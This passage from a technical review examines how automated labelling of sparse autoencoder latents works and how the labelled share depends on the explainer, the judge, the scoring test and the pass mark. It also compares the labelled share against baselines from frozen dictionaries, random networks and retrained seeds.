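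Paulo and Belrose had two people judge the same 40 latents, with three to five sets of passages for each. The two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had correlations of 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. In the larger sample of 56 latents, human and model scores had a correlation of about 0.85.

Two raters can rank the latents in a similar order, and so have highly correlated scores, but still report different labelled shares. If one rater scores every latent 15 points higher than the other, the correlation is perfect, but the latents that the stricter rater scores between 65 and 80 percent pass an 80 percent threshold only with the more generous rater's scores. Something similar happened with the 56 latents, where the human scores were mostly higher than the model's.

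The most recent of these studies again had people write labels in words. Jin and colleagues recruited three annotators from a university and gave them 30 latents from two kinds of dictionary trained on Gemma-2-2B. For each latent, an annotator read passages on which it fired, with the strongest first, wrote a description of at most 30 words, and used it to predict which of 15 new passages would activate the latent. On average, an annotator's 450 predictions matched those of GPT-5-mini, which did the same task, 97.3 percent of the time.

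This number measures how often people and a model made the same prediction, not the share of latents labelled, and two raters can agree on a wrong prediction. Agreement is also easy on many of the passages. In the sample question that Jin and colleagues print, for a latent that fires on words for round shapes, nine of the 15 passages have no such word. Two raters who only ruled those out would already agree on 60 percent of the answers. A stricter comparison is the correlation between the scores that each latent received from humans and from the model, which was 0.74, 0.63 and 0.86 for the three annotators.

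### The 70 percent figure

Some accounts of *Towards Monosemanticity* also include the claim that human raters could make sense of 70 percent of latents. In *A Review of Towards Monosemanticity*, on the website of the company Galileo, Bronsdon writes that the researchers extracted nearly 15,000 latents from the residual stream at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, and that raters found 70 percent of them "cleanly mapped to single concepts". But Bricken and colleagues trained their dictionaries on the MLP activations of a one-layer model, and did most of their analysis on a dictionary of 4,096 latents.

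The description doesn't match the experiment, so readers can't tell from it which latents the 70 percent refers to or whether the total included dead and very rare ones. The paper also reports a figure of 79 percent, but that is the loss recovered, not a share of latents.

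## How the choice of explainer and scoring test changes the share left unlabelled

People can judge a few hundred latents, but a dictionary can have millions, so most studies use language models instead. One model, the explainer, reads passages on which a latent fires and writes a label. Another, the judge, reads the label and some new passages and predicts which of them make the latent fire. The latent counts as labelled if enough of the predictions are right. The share left unlabelled therefore depends on the text, the two models, the choice of passages and the pass mark, as well as on the latents themselves. *SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) tested names for 11,082 latents, and the same answers give a labelled share of 2 percent or 29 percent depending on the pass mark.

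### From text to label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a pipeline that several later studies follow. They ran 10 million tokens of text through a model, 256 tokens at a time, and recorded when each latent fired. For each latent they picked 40 passages of 32 tokens, marked the tokens on which it fired and listed how strongly it fired on each. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, an openly available language model, read the passages and wrote a label. The researchers estimate that this costs \$200 per million latents. A judge then tested each label on other passages.

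Some latents are excluded before labelling because they rarely fire on the chosen text. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, 30 percent fired no more than 200 times in the 10 million tokens, and 15 percent never fired. On text closer to the dictionary's training data, the figures were 15 percent and 1 percent. If researchers labelled only latents that fired more than 200 times, switching to this text would halve the share they left out.

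Using specialised text leaves far more latents unlabelled. Shen collected 20,000 passages from the rules on who may take part in clinical trials, and kept the latents that fired on at least 30 passages but on no more than a quarter of them. Only 11,082 of the dictionary's 65,536 latents qualified. The other 83 percent got no name, but that doesn't show they can't be named, since a latent for Korean text, for example, would hardly ever fire on these passages.

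An explainer's label depends on which passages it sees. Paulo and colleagues found that an explainer shown only the passages that activate a latent most strongly tends to write a concise, specific label that fits those passages and misses the rest. When it sees passages from every tenth of the activation range, its label can be so broad that it means little. They also expect poor labels for latents that respond to something spread over more than 32 tokens. Such a latent would count as unlabelled, although longer passages might have been enough to label it.

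In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave their explainer, GPT-5.5, the five passages that activated each latent most strongly and five random ones. They added the random passages because the strongest were often nearly alike, and the explainer tended to describe their surface wording. One latent fires on the sign "<=", but only inside a binary search, a method for finding an item in a sorted list. The explainer labelled it "Binary search loop condition". An explainer shown only the active token could not have been more specific than "less than or equal to".

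Passages that activate a latent strongly can also differ noticeably from those that activate it weakly. Paulo and Belrose ran a version of their odd-one-out test in which all five passages activated the same latent, four from the strongest tenth of its range and one from the weakest. Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weak one 51 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. A label based on the strongest passages will often not fit the weakest.

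### How the tests score a label

In 2023, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 and scored the labels by **simulation**. The judge reads a label and a passage and predicts how strongly the unit fires on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they are unrelated. Simulating hundreds of passages per unit would take a lot of compute, so researchers usually mix the passages with the strongest activations with random ones. A label that fits the strongest passages can then score well even if it wrongly predicts firing on similar text, because random passages seldom contain such text. For example, the label "stop" can earn a high score for a unit that fires only on "don't stop" and "can't stop".

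Paulo and colleagues prefer to treat a label as a classifier that separates the passages on which a latent fires from those on which it doesn't. A latent is silent nearly everywhere, so they argue that getting on and off right would capture most of the variation in its activations. They propose several cheaper tests on this basis:

- In **detection**, the judge decides whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage. It doesn't need to know on which token.
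- In **fuzzing**, each passage has some tokens marked, and the judge decides whether the marks are in the right place.
- In **surprisal scoring**, a language model reads the passage after the label and again after a fixed dummy label. A good label makes the passage easier to predict when the latent fires on it, and does so less when the latent is silent.
- In **embedding scoring**, a small model turns the label and the passages into vectors. A good label lies closer to the passages on which the latent fires.

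Detection and fuzzing catch different faults in a label. Suppose a latent fires on "the" in mathematical text, and its label is "the word *the*". The label scores well in fuzzing, because the judge accepts passages where "the" is marked and rejects passages where another word is marked. The label is nearly useless in detection, because almost every passage contains "the". The label "mathematical text" would do well in detection but worse in fuzzing.

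Surprisal and embedding scoring produce an AUROC, the probability that a passage on which the latent fires scores higher than one on which it doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. Surprisal scores agreed least with the other tests, and embedding scoring can use a model small enough to miss distinctions that a larger judge would detect.

Shen adds a generation test. A model writes five passages from the label, and the label scores well if the latent fires more strongly on them than on passages written for other labels. This exposes labels that are too broad. Given the label "stop", the model would write many sentences without negation, and the latent would not fire on them. A label that is too narrow can still get a perfect score.

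Gao and colleagues' token patterns can be scored without a judge, because a program can match them against a text and calculate precision and recall. Token patterns can't express a meaning that doesn't depend on a few particular words, so a latent can score badly on this test and still have a good label in ordinary language.

An invented example shows how much the choice of silent passages matters. Suppose a text contains the word "stop" 1,000 times, and a latent fires on the 50 occurrences that follow a negation, 30 of which are "don't stop". The table lists three possible labels, and its last two columns give each label's accuracy in a detection test where the latent fires on half of the passages.

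| Label | Precision | Recall | Detection, silent passages random | Detection, silent passages contain "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 5% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| "don't stop" | 100% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| "stop" after a negation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the passages where the feature is inactive are chosen at random and none contains "stop", the label "stop" scores as well as the correct label and better than "don't stop". With harder inactive passages, "stop" scores no better than guessing.

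Using hard passages doesn't remove the problem of false alarms described earlier, because the latent fires on half of the test passages but on very few passages in real text. Suppose a label is correct for about 95 percent of active passages and 95 percent of silent ones. If the latent fires on one in 1,000 passages of real text, only about 2 percent of the passages that fit the label will activate it.

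### What happens when the pass mark changes

In Shen's first test, the explainer saw six passages on which a latent fired and six on which it didn't, and proposed two names. A judge then received the names and 12 new passages, again half active and half silent, and picked the active ones for each name. Shen used the same model, deepseek-v4-flash, in both roles and kept the better of the two names. The score was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

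$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

$TP$ and $TN$ count the passages that the judge correctly called active and silent, $FP$ counts false alarms and $FN$ counts misses. A perfect judge gets 1, and guessing gives 0 on average. The pass mark was 0.7, which on 12 passages allows one error, or two errors of the same kind. Other pass marks give very different shares:

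| Pass mark | Latents that pass | Share of the 11,082 |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 passages right | 181 | 1.6% |
| At most one error | 768 | 6.9% |
| MCC of at least 0.7 | 1,772 | 16.0% |
| F1 of at least 0.7 | 3,196 | 28.8% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. An F1 of 0.7 is easier to reach than it looks, because a judge who called all 12 passages active would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67. The median name scored 0.60, so at least half of the names scored lower than that judge would.

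Some of the 1,772 names must have passed by luck. If the judge tossed a coin for each passage, a name would pass about 1 percent of the time. With two names to choose from, the rate would be about 2 percent, or some 230 names out of 11,082. Mediocre names are much more likely to pass by luck. A name that lets the judge classify 75 percent of passages correctly will pass about a quarter of the time, and the better of two such names will pass nearly half the time.

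The second test gives some idea of how many of the passing names are reliable. Shen had used the verified names to predict whether a clinical trial would be completed, and the predictor relied on 162 latents. The explainer wrote new names for all 162, with separate sets of trials used to write the names, choose between them and score them. The final score came from ten active and ten silent passages, so an MCC of 0.7 allows three errors and 0.9 allows one. The standard version used the active passages on which the latent fired most strongly, while the harder version used active passages spread evenly from weak to strong.

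| Units tested | Standard, MCC ≥ 0.7 | Standard, MCC ≥ 0.9 | Harder, MCC ≥ 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 162 SAE latents | 46% | 23% | 25% |
| 92 neurons | 25% | 8% | 7% |
| 162 random directions | 20% | 6% | 4% |

All 162 latents already had a name that passed, but more than half failed when the explainer named them again. The 46 percent is therefore the share of previously passing latents that passed again, not the labelled share of the dictionary. Adding weak activations to the test roughly halved the share, as did cutting the allowed errors from three to one.

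The comparison with neurons and random directions unfairly favours the SAE because Shen took the latents from the pool with verified names, while the neurons and random directions only had to be present in 1 to 50 percent of the trials. This screening could explain some of the gap between 46 and 20 percent. The gap is proportionally wider in the harder test, where latents pass six times as often as random directions, compared with just over twice as often in the standard test. On another task, predicting how many people a trial would enrol, 16 percent of 107 latents passed the harder test, compared with 7 percent of the neurons and 7 percent of the random directions. Only 28 neurons were tested on that task, so the difference between latents and neurons could be chance.

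More effort by the explainer can also move latents out of the unlabelled group. For the enrolment task, Shen returned to 474 latents with new text and up to three rounds of naming and testing. After this, 107 names passed on 32 new passages, and 41 of them belonged to latents that had no verified name before. Shen changed the text and the number of rounds at once, so part of the gain may come from each.

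Comparing results across studies doesn't isolate the effect of the explainer either. Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B, Shen used deepseek-v4-flash, and Zhuo and colleagues used GPT-5.5, but they also used different dictionaries and examples.

The effect of the judge is easier to see. In Paulo and Belrose's odd-one-out test, Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model tested, was right only 27 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for people and 20 percent for guessing. A researcher who relied on that model would conclude that almost none of the features in the dictionary make sense. Among strong models, the choice seems to matter much less. When Jin and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with the larger GPT-5 as judge, the average score for each of five kinds of dictionary changed by less than one percentage point. But the two models come from the same developer, so they may make similar mistakes.

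### Labels for what a latent does to the output

The labels so far describe the text on which a latent fires, but a label can instead describe what the latent makes the model write. Paulo and colleagues found a latent near the end of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. The text on which it fires has no simple description, and its detection score is only 0.6. They argue that such latents are easier to describe by their effects, because the explainer only has to notice a pattern in the output. To describe when the latent fires, the explainer would have to work out roughly what the model had computed up to that point.

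They test labels of this kind by **intervention scoring**. They let the model write some text as usual, and then write again with the latent's activation changed. A judge reads both texts, and the score is how much more probable the label becomes after the changed text:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(\text{label} \mid \text{changed text})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(\text{label} \mid \text{normal text})\right]$$

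If the judge gives "words about reputation" a probability of 1 in 1,000 after the normal text and 1 in 50 after the changed text, the score is $\ln 20$, or about 3. The intervention has to be equally strong for every latent, because a strong enough one can make the model repeat the same few words whatever the prompt, and even a meaningless latent would then be easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues measure strength by how much the intervention changes the model's next-token probabilities.

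Output labels describe some latents that input labels miss, as the reputation latent shows, but it is unclear how many. Zhuo and colleagues gave their explainer the ten passages along with the ten tokens whose scores the latent raises most and the ten it lowers most. They found these tokens by applying the model's final output matrix directly to the latent's direction. A latent that mainly promotes a word gets a label such as "Say however". The explainer could also answer "Uninterpretable" if neither the passages nor the tokens formed a pattern. The researchers do not report how often it did so, and they did not score the labels on new text, so we can't tell how much adding the tokens lowered the unlabelled share.

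Accepting either kind of label also gives every latent two chances to pass. If a meaningless latent passes each test 5 percent of the time, and the tests are independent, it will pass at least one almost 10 percent of the time.

The two kinds of label are not interchangeable either. A reader can't tell from the output label "say however" when the latent fires, and so can't use it to compute the latent's activations from the text. An input label leaves out what the latent does to the model's output. Paulo and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Huang and others, which found that the usual scores are a poor guide to how well a neuron's label predicts the effect of intervening on it. A latent could therefore pass detection and still do something in the model that its label doesn't mention.

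### Whether model judges agree with people

GPT-5-mini matched Jin and colleagues' three annotators on 97.3 percent of predictions, but the average correlation of 0.74 between their scores comes from only 30 latents. At that sample size, a single correlation of 0.74 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.52 to 0.87. The annotators also wrote their own labels, so a low correlation could mean that they understood a latent differently, or that they understood it equally well but worded the label less usefully for the prediction task. The researchers describe the annotators' English as high-school level, which could matter for latents that depend on subtle differences in meaning.

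Paulo and Belrose compared several automated tests with people's scores on the odd-one-out test, using the same 56 latents. A strong language model taking the odd-one-out test had a correlation of 0.84 with people's scores, compared with 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.50 for detection and 0.48 for a fast method called example embedding scoring. Example embedding scoring uses no label and instead has a model with 22 million parameters check whether passages that activate the latent resemble each other more than they resemble other passages. The model processes each passage as a whole and is poor at identifying which token matters, so its AUROC was close to 0.5, the level of guessing, for most strengths of activation.

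Detection's correlation is 0.50, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.27 to 0.67 from 56 latents. Detection scores the label as well as the latent, while the odd-one-out test scores only the latent. If people can see a latent's pattern but the explainer describes it badly, the latent scores high with people and low on detection. Much of the disagreement between the two tests could therefore come from poor labels rather than from the judge's errors. In that case, some latents in the unlabelled share have a pattern that a better explainer could put into words.

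### No label, and a label that is too broad

A pass mark groups different kinds of failure together. The latent may have fired too rarely for anyone to test it, the explainer may have found no pattern, or the label may be roughly right but too broad or too narrow. Precision and recall can separate some of these cases. Gao and colleagues' token pattern with a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56 was right but too narrow, while their pattern with a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05 explained almost nothing. The label "stop" in the invented example, with a precision of 0.05 and a recall of 1.00, is too broad.

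Combining precision and recall into an F1 score hides whether a label is too broad, too narrow or of little use. The F1 score is 0.71 for the narrow pattern and 0.10 for "stop", which is close to the 0.05 for the pattern that explains almost nothing, although adding "after a negation" would make "stop" a perfect label. With separate scores, a researcher can see that a label with high recall and low precision needs narrowing, that one with the reverse needs broadening, and that one with low scores on both gives them nothing to start from.

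Some latents also pass with labels that are too broad or too narrow. Of the 1,772 names that passed Shen's first test, 1,004 either failed to fit two of the six active passages or wrongly fitted two of the six silent ones. One verified name is "listing specific cancer subtypes or anatomical sites". In a rectal cancer trial that Shen uses as an example, this latent fires most strongly on the passage "Limited legal capacity or legal incapacity". The name doesn't describe that passage, but the latent still counts as labelled.

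A wrong label can be worse than a missing one for someone searching a dictionary for a particular behaviour. A researcher who wants to know how the model handles negation might search the labels for "negation" and then read through the unlabelled latents by hand. They could find a negation latent that had no label, but they would miss one wrongly labelled "stop".

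## What a high labelled share shows: random dictionaries, untrained networks and retrained dictionaries

An accurate label describes the text on which a latent fires. Text has its own patterns, such as recurring words and topic-specific vocabulary, and a latent could pick these up even if the network never uses them or has learned nothing. To find out how much of a labelled share arises this way, researchers label dictionaries that had little or no chance of finding learned features and count how many labels pass.

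### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Gemma 2 2B, and kept one part of some of them at or near its random starting values:

- With a **frozen decoder**, the direction of each latent stays random throughout training. The encoder still learns when each latent should fire.
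- With a **soft-frozen decoder**, each direction can move a little. Its cosine similarity with its starting direction (1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular) has to stay at 0.8 or above, which allows a turn of about 37 degrees.
- With a **frozen encoder**, chance decides which activations suit each latent. Training adjusts only the threshold for firing and the decoder.

Each dictionary had 73,728 latents and was trained on 500 million tokens. The label test used dictionaries with about 160 latents active per token, and the researchers drew 200 live latents from each variant. GPT-4o-mini wrote a label for each latent from up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly. It then used the label to predict whether the latent was active in each of 100 new passages, half of them random passages where it was inactive. The score is the accuracy of these predictions, so guessing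 gives 0.5.

The fully trained dictionary scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. Their explained variance (1 minus FVU) was 0.85 and 0.79, respectively. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on the usual metrics don't guarantee that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

The soft-frozen dictionary is less random than it sounds, though. Its encoder learns freely and determines when each latent fires, which is what the label score depends on. Its directions can also turn further towards a feature than the 0.8 limit suggests. A latent that starts out perpendicular to a feature can turn until their cosine similarity is 0.6, whereas two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The researchers calculate that the chance of a given feature having a similarity of at least 0.8 with any starting direction is below 1 in $10^{315}$.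 That rules out a close match, but a latent with a similarity of 0.6 could still detect the feature fairly well.

The frozen encoder is a better control for labels, and it did much worse. About 30 percent of its latents scored above 0.7. The trained dictionary averaged 0.90, and since no score can exceed 1, at least two thirds of its latents must have scored 0.7 or higher. The label test therefore separates the two dictionaries. But 30 percent is a lot for latents that respond to random projections, and some of the best latents in the frozen dictionaries had labels as abstract as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

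Korznikov and colleagues ran three other tests with three random seeds each. In sparse probing, a simple classifier tries to detect a concept, such as positive sentiment, from the one or five latents that track it best. In causal editing, researchers replace some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still treating its people as French speakers. These are the averages for one design, BatchTopK, which applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch of tokens instead of to each token:

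| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The trained dictionary explained significantly more variance than a frozen one in all 30 comparisons, across three model layers and two SAE designs. It was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing with one latent, and in 20 of 30 on causal editing.

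The causal editing score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves the others alone, so even an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen dictionary explained none of the variance and its probes were at chance, yet it scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained dictionary. A near tie with a random dictionary means little at that layer, because the trained dictionary barely beats an edit that does nothing. The test is more informative at the Gemma layer in the table, where the soft-frozen dictionary still matched the trained one.

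The researchers also tested whether a dictionary that reconstructs activations well has found the right directions. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Dictionaries with the right size and L0 explained 71 percent of the variance. The TopK design recovered 43 percent of the true directions, and three other designs recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most frequent. These percentages may not carry over to language models, because real features probably don't fire independently as these did.

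### Networks with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the network instead of freezing the dictionary. They trained ordinary TopK SAEs on three randomized versions of the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they replaced every weight matrix with random noise of the same mean and variance, in another they kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) and randomized the rest, and in the third they used the saved weights from before training began. For each SAE, they labelled 100 latents and scored the labels by fuzzing.

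In many settings, the latents from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. The exception was a control in which the researchers gave a trained network a fresh random vector for every token, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared. Labels for that network did little better than guessing.

The control suggests why the random networks score so well. In a random network, the word "tasks" has a random vector, but the vector is the same each time the word appears, and the residual stream carries it up through the layers. An SAE can learn a latent for that vector, and a label that mentions tasks will then be accurate. Heap and colleagues show such a latent from layer 24 of a 6.9-billion-parameter model in which only the embeddings were trained. In all three passages shown, it fires only on "tasks". Its label begins "Nouns mostly referring to tasks,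 responsibilities or jobs to be accomplished", which describes a concept, although the latent detects a single word.

The algebra behind this is short. Suppose the activation vector is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a long list of mostly zero values and the columns of $D$ are directions. A random layer that multiplies $x$ by a matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

A linear layer keeps the same sparse list of features but gives them new directions, which an SAE can look for just as well. Layers with a nonlinear function are harder to analyse, but a random one may even add sparsity. When Heap and colleagues passed structureless Gaussian noise through a small random network, SAEs could describe the output with fewer active latents than the input. They leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve the structure of text or create their own.

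The gap between trained and random networks was wider for the smallest models, possibly in part because their dictionaries were smaller. Each dictionary had 64 times as many latents as the network had dimensions, so the largest model's had 262,144 and the smallest model's had 32,768. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so only the larger dictionary had enough latents to give every token its own. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that label scores did distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

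Other tests separate the two kinds of network more clearly. Heap and colleagues measured how widely a latent's activation is spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation, over its strongest passages, that falls on token $t$. A latent that fires only on "tasks" has an entropy $H$ of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight different words has 3 bits. The entropy rose with depth in the trained networks but stayed low in the random ones. Only the trained networks had a clear group of latents that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate labels.

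Heap and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison on networks that process chess games, in which SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that language is unusual because its concepts are tied to rare words, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, needn't be rare. If they are right, the label scores are least informative on language models, where researchers mostly use them.

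Heap and colleagues first titled the paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, then changed the title to put the fault in the metrics. They say they are not claiming that SAEs learn nothing more from trained networks than from random ones. They also accept that an SAE could be describing a random network faithfully, since passing tokens along is a simple computation. The labels would then be correct, but they would describe something the network does without training.

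### Dictionaries trained again from a different seed

If a dictionary listed the network's own variables, training it again should produce much the same list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained nine dictionaries of 32,768 latents on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia 160M. The runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. For every two dictionaries, they paired up the latents to maximize average similarity, once by encoder and once by decoder. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

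Two of these dictionaries shared 42 percent of their latents. Across all nine, about 35 percent of the latents in each dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. These add up to some 103,000 latents, three times the size of a single dictionary. On Llama 3 8B, two runs with 131,000 latents each shared only 30 percent. Overlap fell as dictionaries got larger or had more active latents, and rose with longer training. Dictionaries trained with the older penalty on the sum of activations were more consistent across runs than TopK dictionaries.

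Latents that appear in only one run are often, but not always, harder to label. Paulo and Belrose labelled the latents of two dictionaries and scored each label by detection on 100 active and 100 silent passages. The average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the latents scored above 0.80. Latents found in more runs scored higher, but a substantial fraction of those found in only one also scored high. One latent without a counterpart responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. The latent paired with it in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and a poor label about characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose picked this pair to show the contrast, so it isn't evidence of how common such cases are.

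In a larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents on GPT-2 and counted, for each latent, how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a similar direction. On average, a latent had a match in about 75 percent of them. That is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42 percent, but the dictionaries were half the size, the model and site were different, and a match required only similar decoder directions. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) defines both this looser kind of measure and the stricter kind, which also compares encoders.

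Most latents in the GPT-2 study reappeared in nearly every other run or in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 percent. Stable latents had 4.5 times as many perfect label scores as unstable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of the labels for unstable latents and 11 percent of those for stable ones, and GPT-5 correctly classified latents as stable or unstable from their labels alone 88 percent of the time.

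Unstable latents also mattered less to the network. The researchers switched off a number of stable latents and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, because unstable latents fire less often. Losing the stable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more, even though switching off the unstable group removed more activations in total. Unstable latents fire on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones, so switching off four unstable latents removes about 1.6 times as many activations as switching off one stable latent.

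However, a latent that reappears in every run doesn't necessarily reflect something the network learned. A latent for the word "tasks" in a random network might also reappear with every seed, because the vector for "tasks" is present whichever seed is used. The unstable latents may be different ways of dividing up the same region of activation space, so what they imply about the network's real features is a separate problem.

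### Whether better labels go with more useful latents

In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a network may not use a feature even if words describe it well. One way to check is to steer the model, by adding a latent's direction to the residual stream while the model writes, and see whether the text changes as expected from the label.

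Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. They gave each SAE an average label score and an average steering score. For steering, a judge rated the text from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

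Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair. Between the rankings by label quality and by steering, it was 0.30, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. So in a random pair of the SAEs, the one with the better labels also steers better about 65 percent of the time. The relationship was strongest for the sparsest dictionaries, at 0.54 with around 50 active latents per token. At 520 active latents it was −0.22, which with only 15 SAEs could easily be chance.

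Wang and colleagues then kept only the latents that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This roughly doubled the steering scores, from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40. The correlation between label scores and the *gain* from this selection was −0.07, and they conclude that interpretability does not help identify the latents that steer best.

That conclusion goes further than the result, because the gain is a percentage of each SAE's original score. If one SAE improves from 0.10 to 0.30 and another from 0.20 to 0.40, the first gains 200 percent and the second 100 percent, although the second steers better both before and after. Label scores could still predict which SAE steers better after selection. The study also compares whole dictionaries, so it doesn't test whether the well-labelled latents *within* a dictionary are the useful ones. The GPT-2 study gives some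 evidence that they are, since its stable latents had both better labels and larger effects, but it measured usefulness by prediction loss, not steering.

### What a labelled share needs beside it

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen dictionaries alongside any new SAE, on the same data with the same settings, and comparing each metric separately. For labels, the comparison also needs the same explainer, judge, passages and pass mark. Harder passages help, because the gap between SAE latents and random directions was proportionally wider in Shen's harder test.

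How much a baseline takes away from a labelled share depends on which baseline it is. Suppose 70 percent of a dictionary's latents pass, compared with 30 percent when the encoder is frozen. If we assume that some share $q$ of the trained latents follow a pattern the dictionary had to learn and always pass, and that the rest pass as often as the frozen ones, then

$$0.70 = q + 0.30\,(1 - q)$$

and $q$ is 57 percent. Now suppose that an ordinary SAE trained on a randomised copy of the network has a labelled share of 65 percent. The same calculation gives 14 percent. The 57 percent is an estimate of what training the dictionary added, and the 14 percent of what training the *network* added.

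The 14 percent probably underestimates how many latents match real features. A trained network also represents which word it is processing, so a latent for "tasks" can be a true feature of the trained network even though a random network has one too. But labels are evidence of what a network has learned only if its labelled share is higher than a random network's. Neither comparison tests whether the labelled latents depend on the choice of seed, so a labelled share should also come with the percentage of labelled latents that reappear when the dictionary is retrained with a different seed.

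## How the labelled share varies across layers, sites and kinds of model

Most label scores describe one layer of one model. Scores differ across layers, sites and kinds of network, but some of the differences are so small that the dictionary's settings could produce them. In the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues got a median detection score of 0.70 from a dictionary of 16,000 latents and 0.74 from one of 131,000. In Pythia 160M, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, doubled the number of active latents (L0) from 32 to 64, and the SAE's average detection score fell from 0.70 to 0.67. Guessing gives 0.50 on this test. A gap of 0.03 or 0.04 between two layers is therefore weak evidence that the layers differ, unless their dictionaries have the same width and L0.

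### Early, middle and late layers

The two most detailed comparisons by depth disagree about the early layers. Paulo and colleagues scored about 300 latents per layer in the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B, using dictionaries of 131,000 latents. Fuzzing and detection scores were lowest in the earliest layers and level after the first few. The number of active latents per token (L0) can't explain the low early scores, because it is only 30 to 36 in the first three dictionaries, and sparser dictionaries usually score higher. But L0 varies between layers, for example from 30 at layer 13 to 56 at layer 14, which could hide a small trend in later layers.

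Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found the reverse in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers. They trained one SAE per layer on the combined output of that layer's attention heads and judged 30 random live latents from each. For each latent, they looked at passages from across its activation range, the earlier tokens it drew information from, and the output tokens it promoted.

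| Layers | L0 | Latents judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| 1–5 | 15–20 | 131 of 150 (87%) |
| 6–10 | 16–21 | 109 of 150 (73%) |
| 11 | 8 | 19 of 30 (63%) |

The two middle rows have nearly the same L0, so L0 can't account for much of the 15-point drop in share between them. That drop has a 95 percent margin of error of about 9 points. The last layer has the second-lowest L0 and nearly the lowest share, the opposite of what sparsity alone would predict. Single layers are too noisy to compare. Layers 2, 3 and 4 scored 97, 77 and 97 percent, and a share of 77 percent from 30 latents has a margin of error of about 15 points.

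The decline may occur because people need more passages and more thought to identify a latent for an abstract pattern than one for a single word. Kissane and colleagues also inspected the ten latents most closely tied to each of the model's 144 attention heads. In layers 0 to 3, these latents mostly responded to single words and pairs of words. In layers 4 to 9, they increasingly responded to grammatical and semantic patterns, and in the last layers they became less abstract again.

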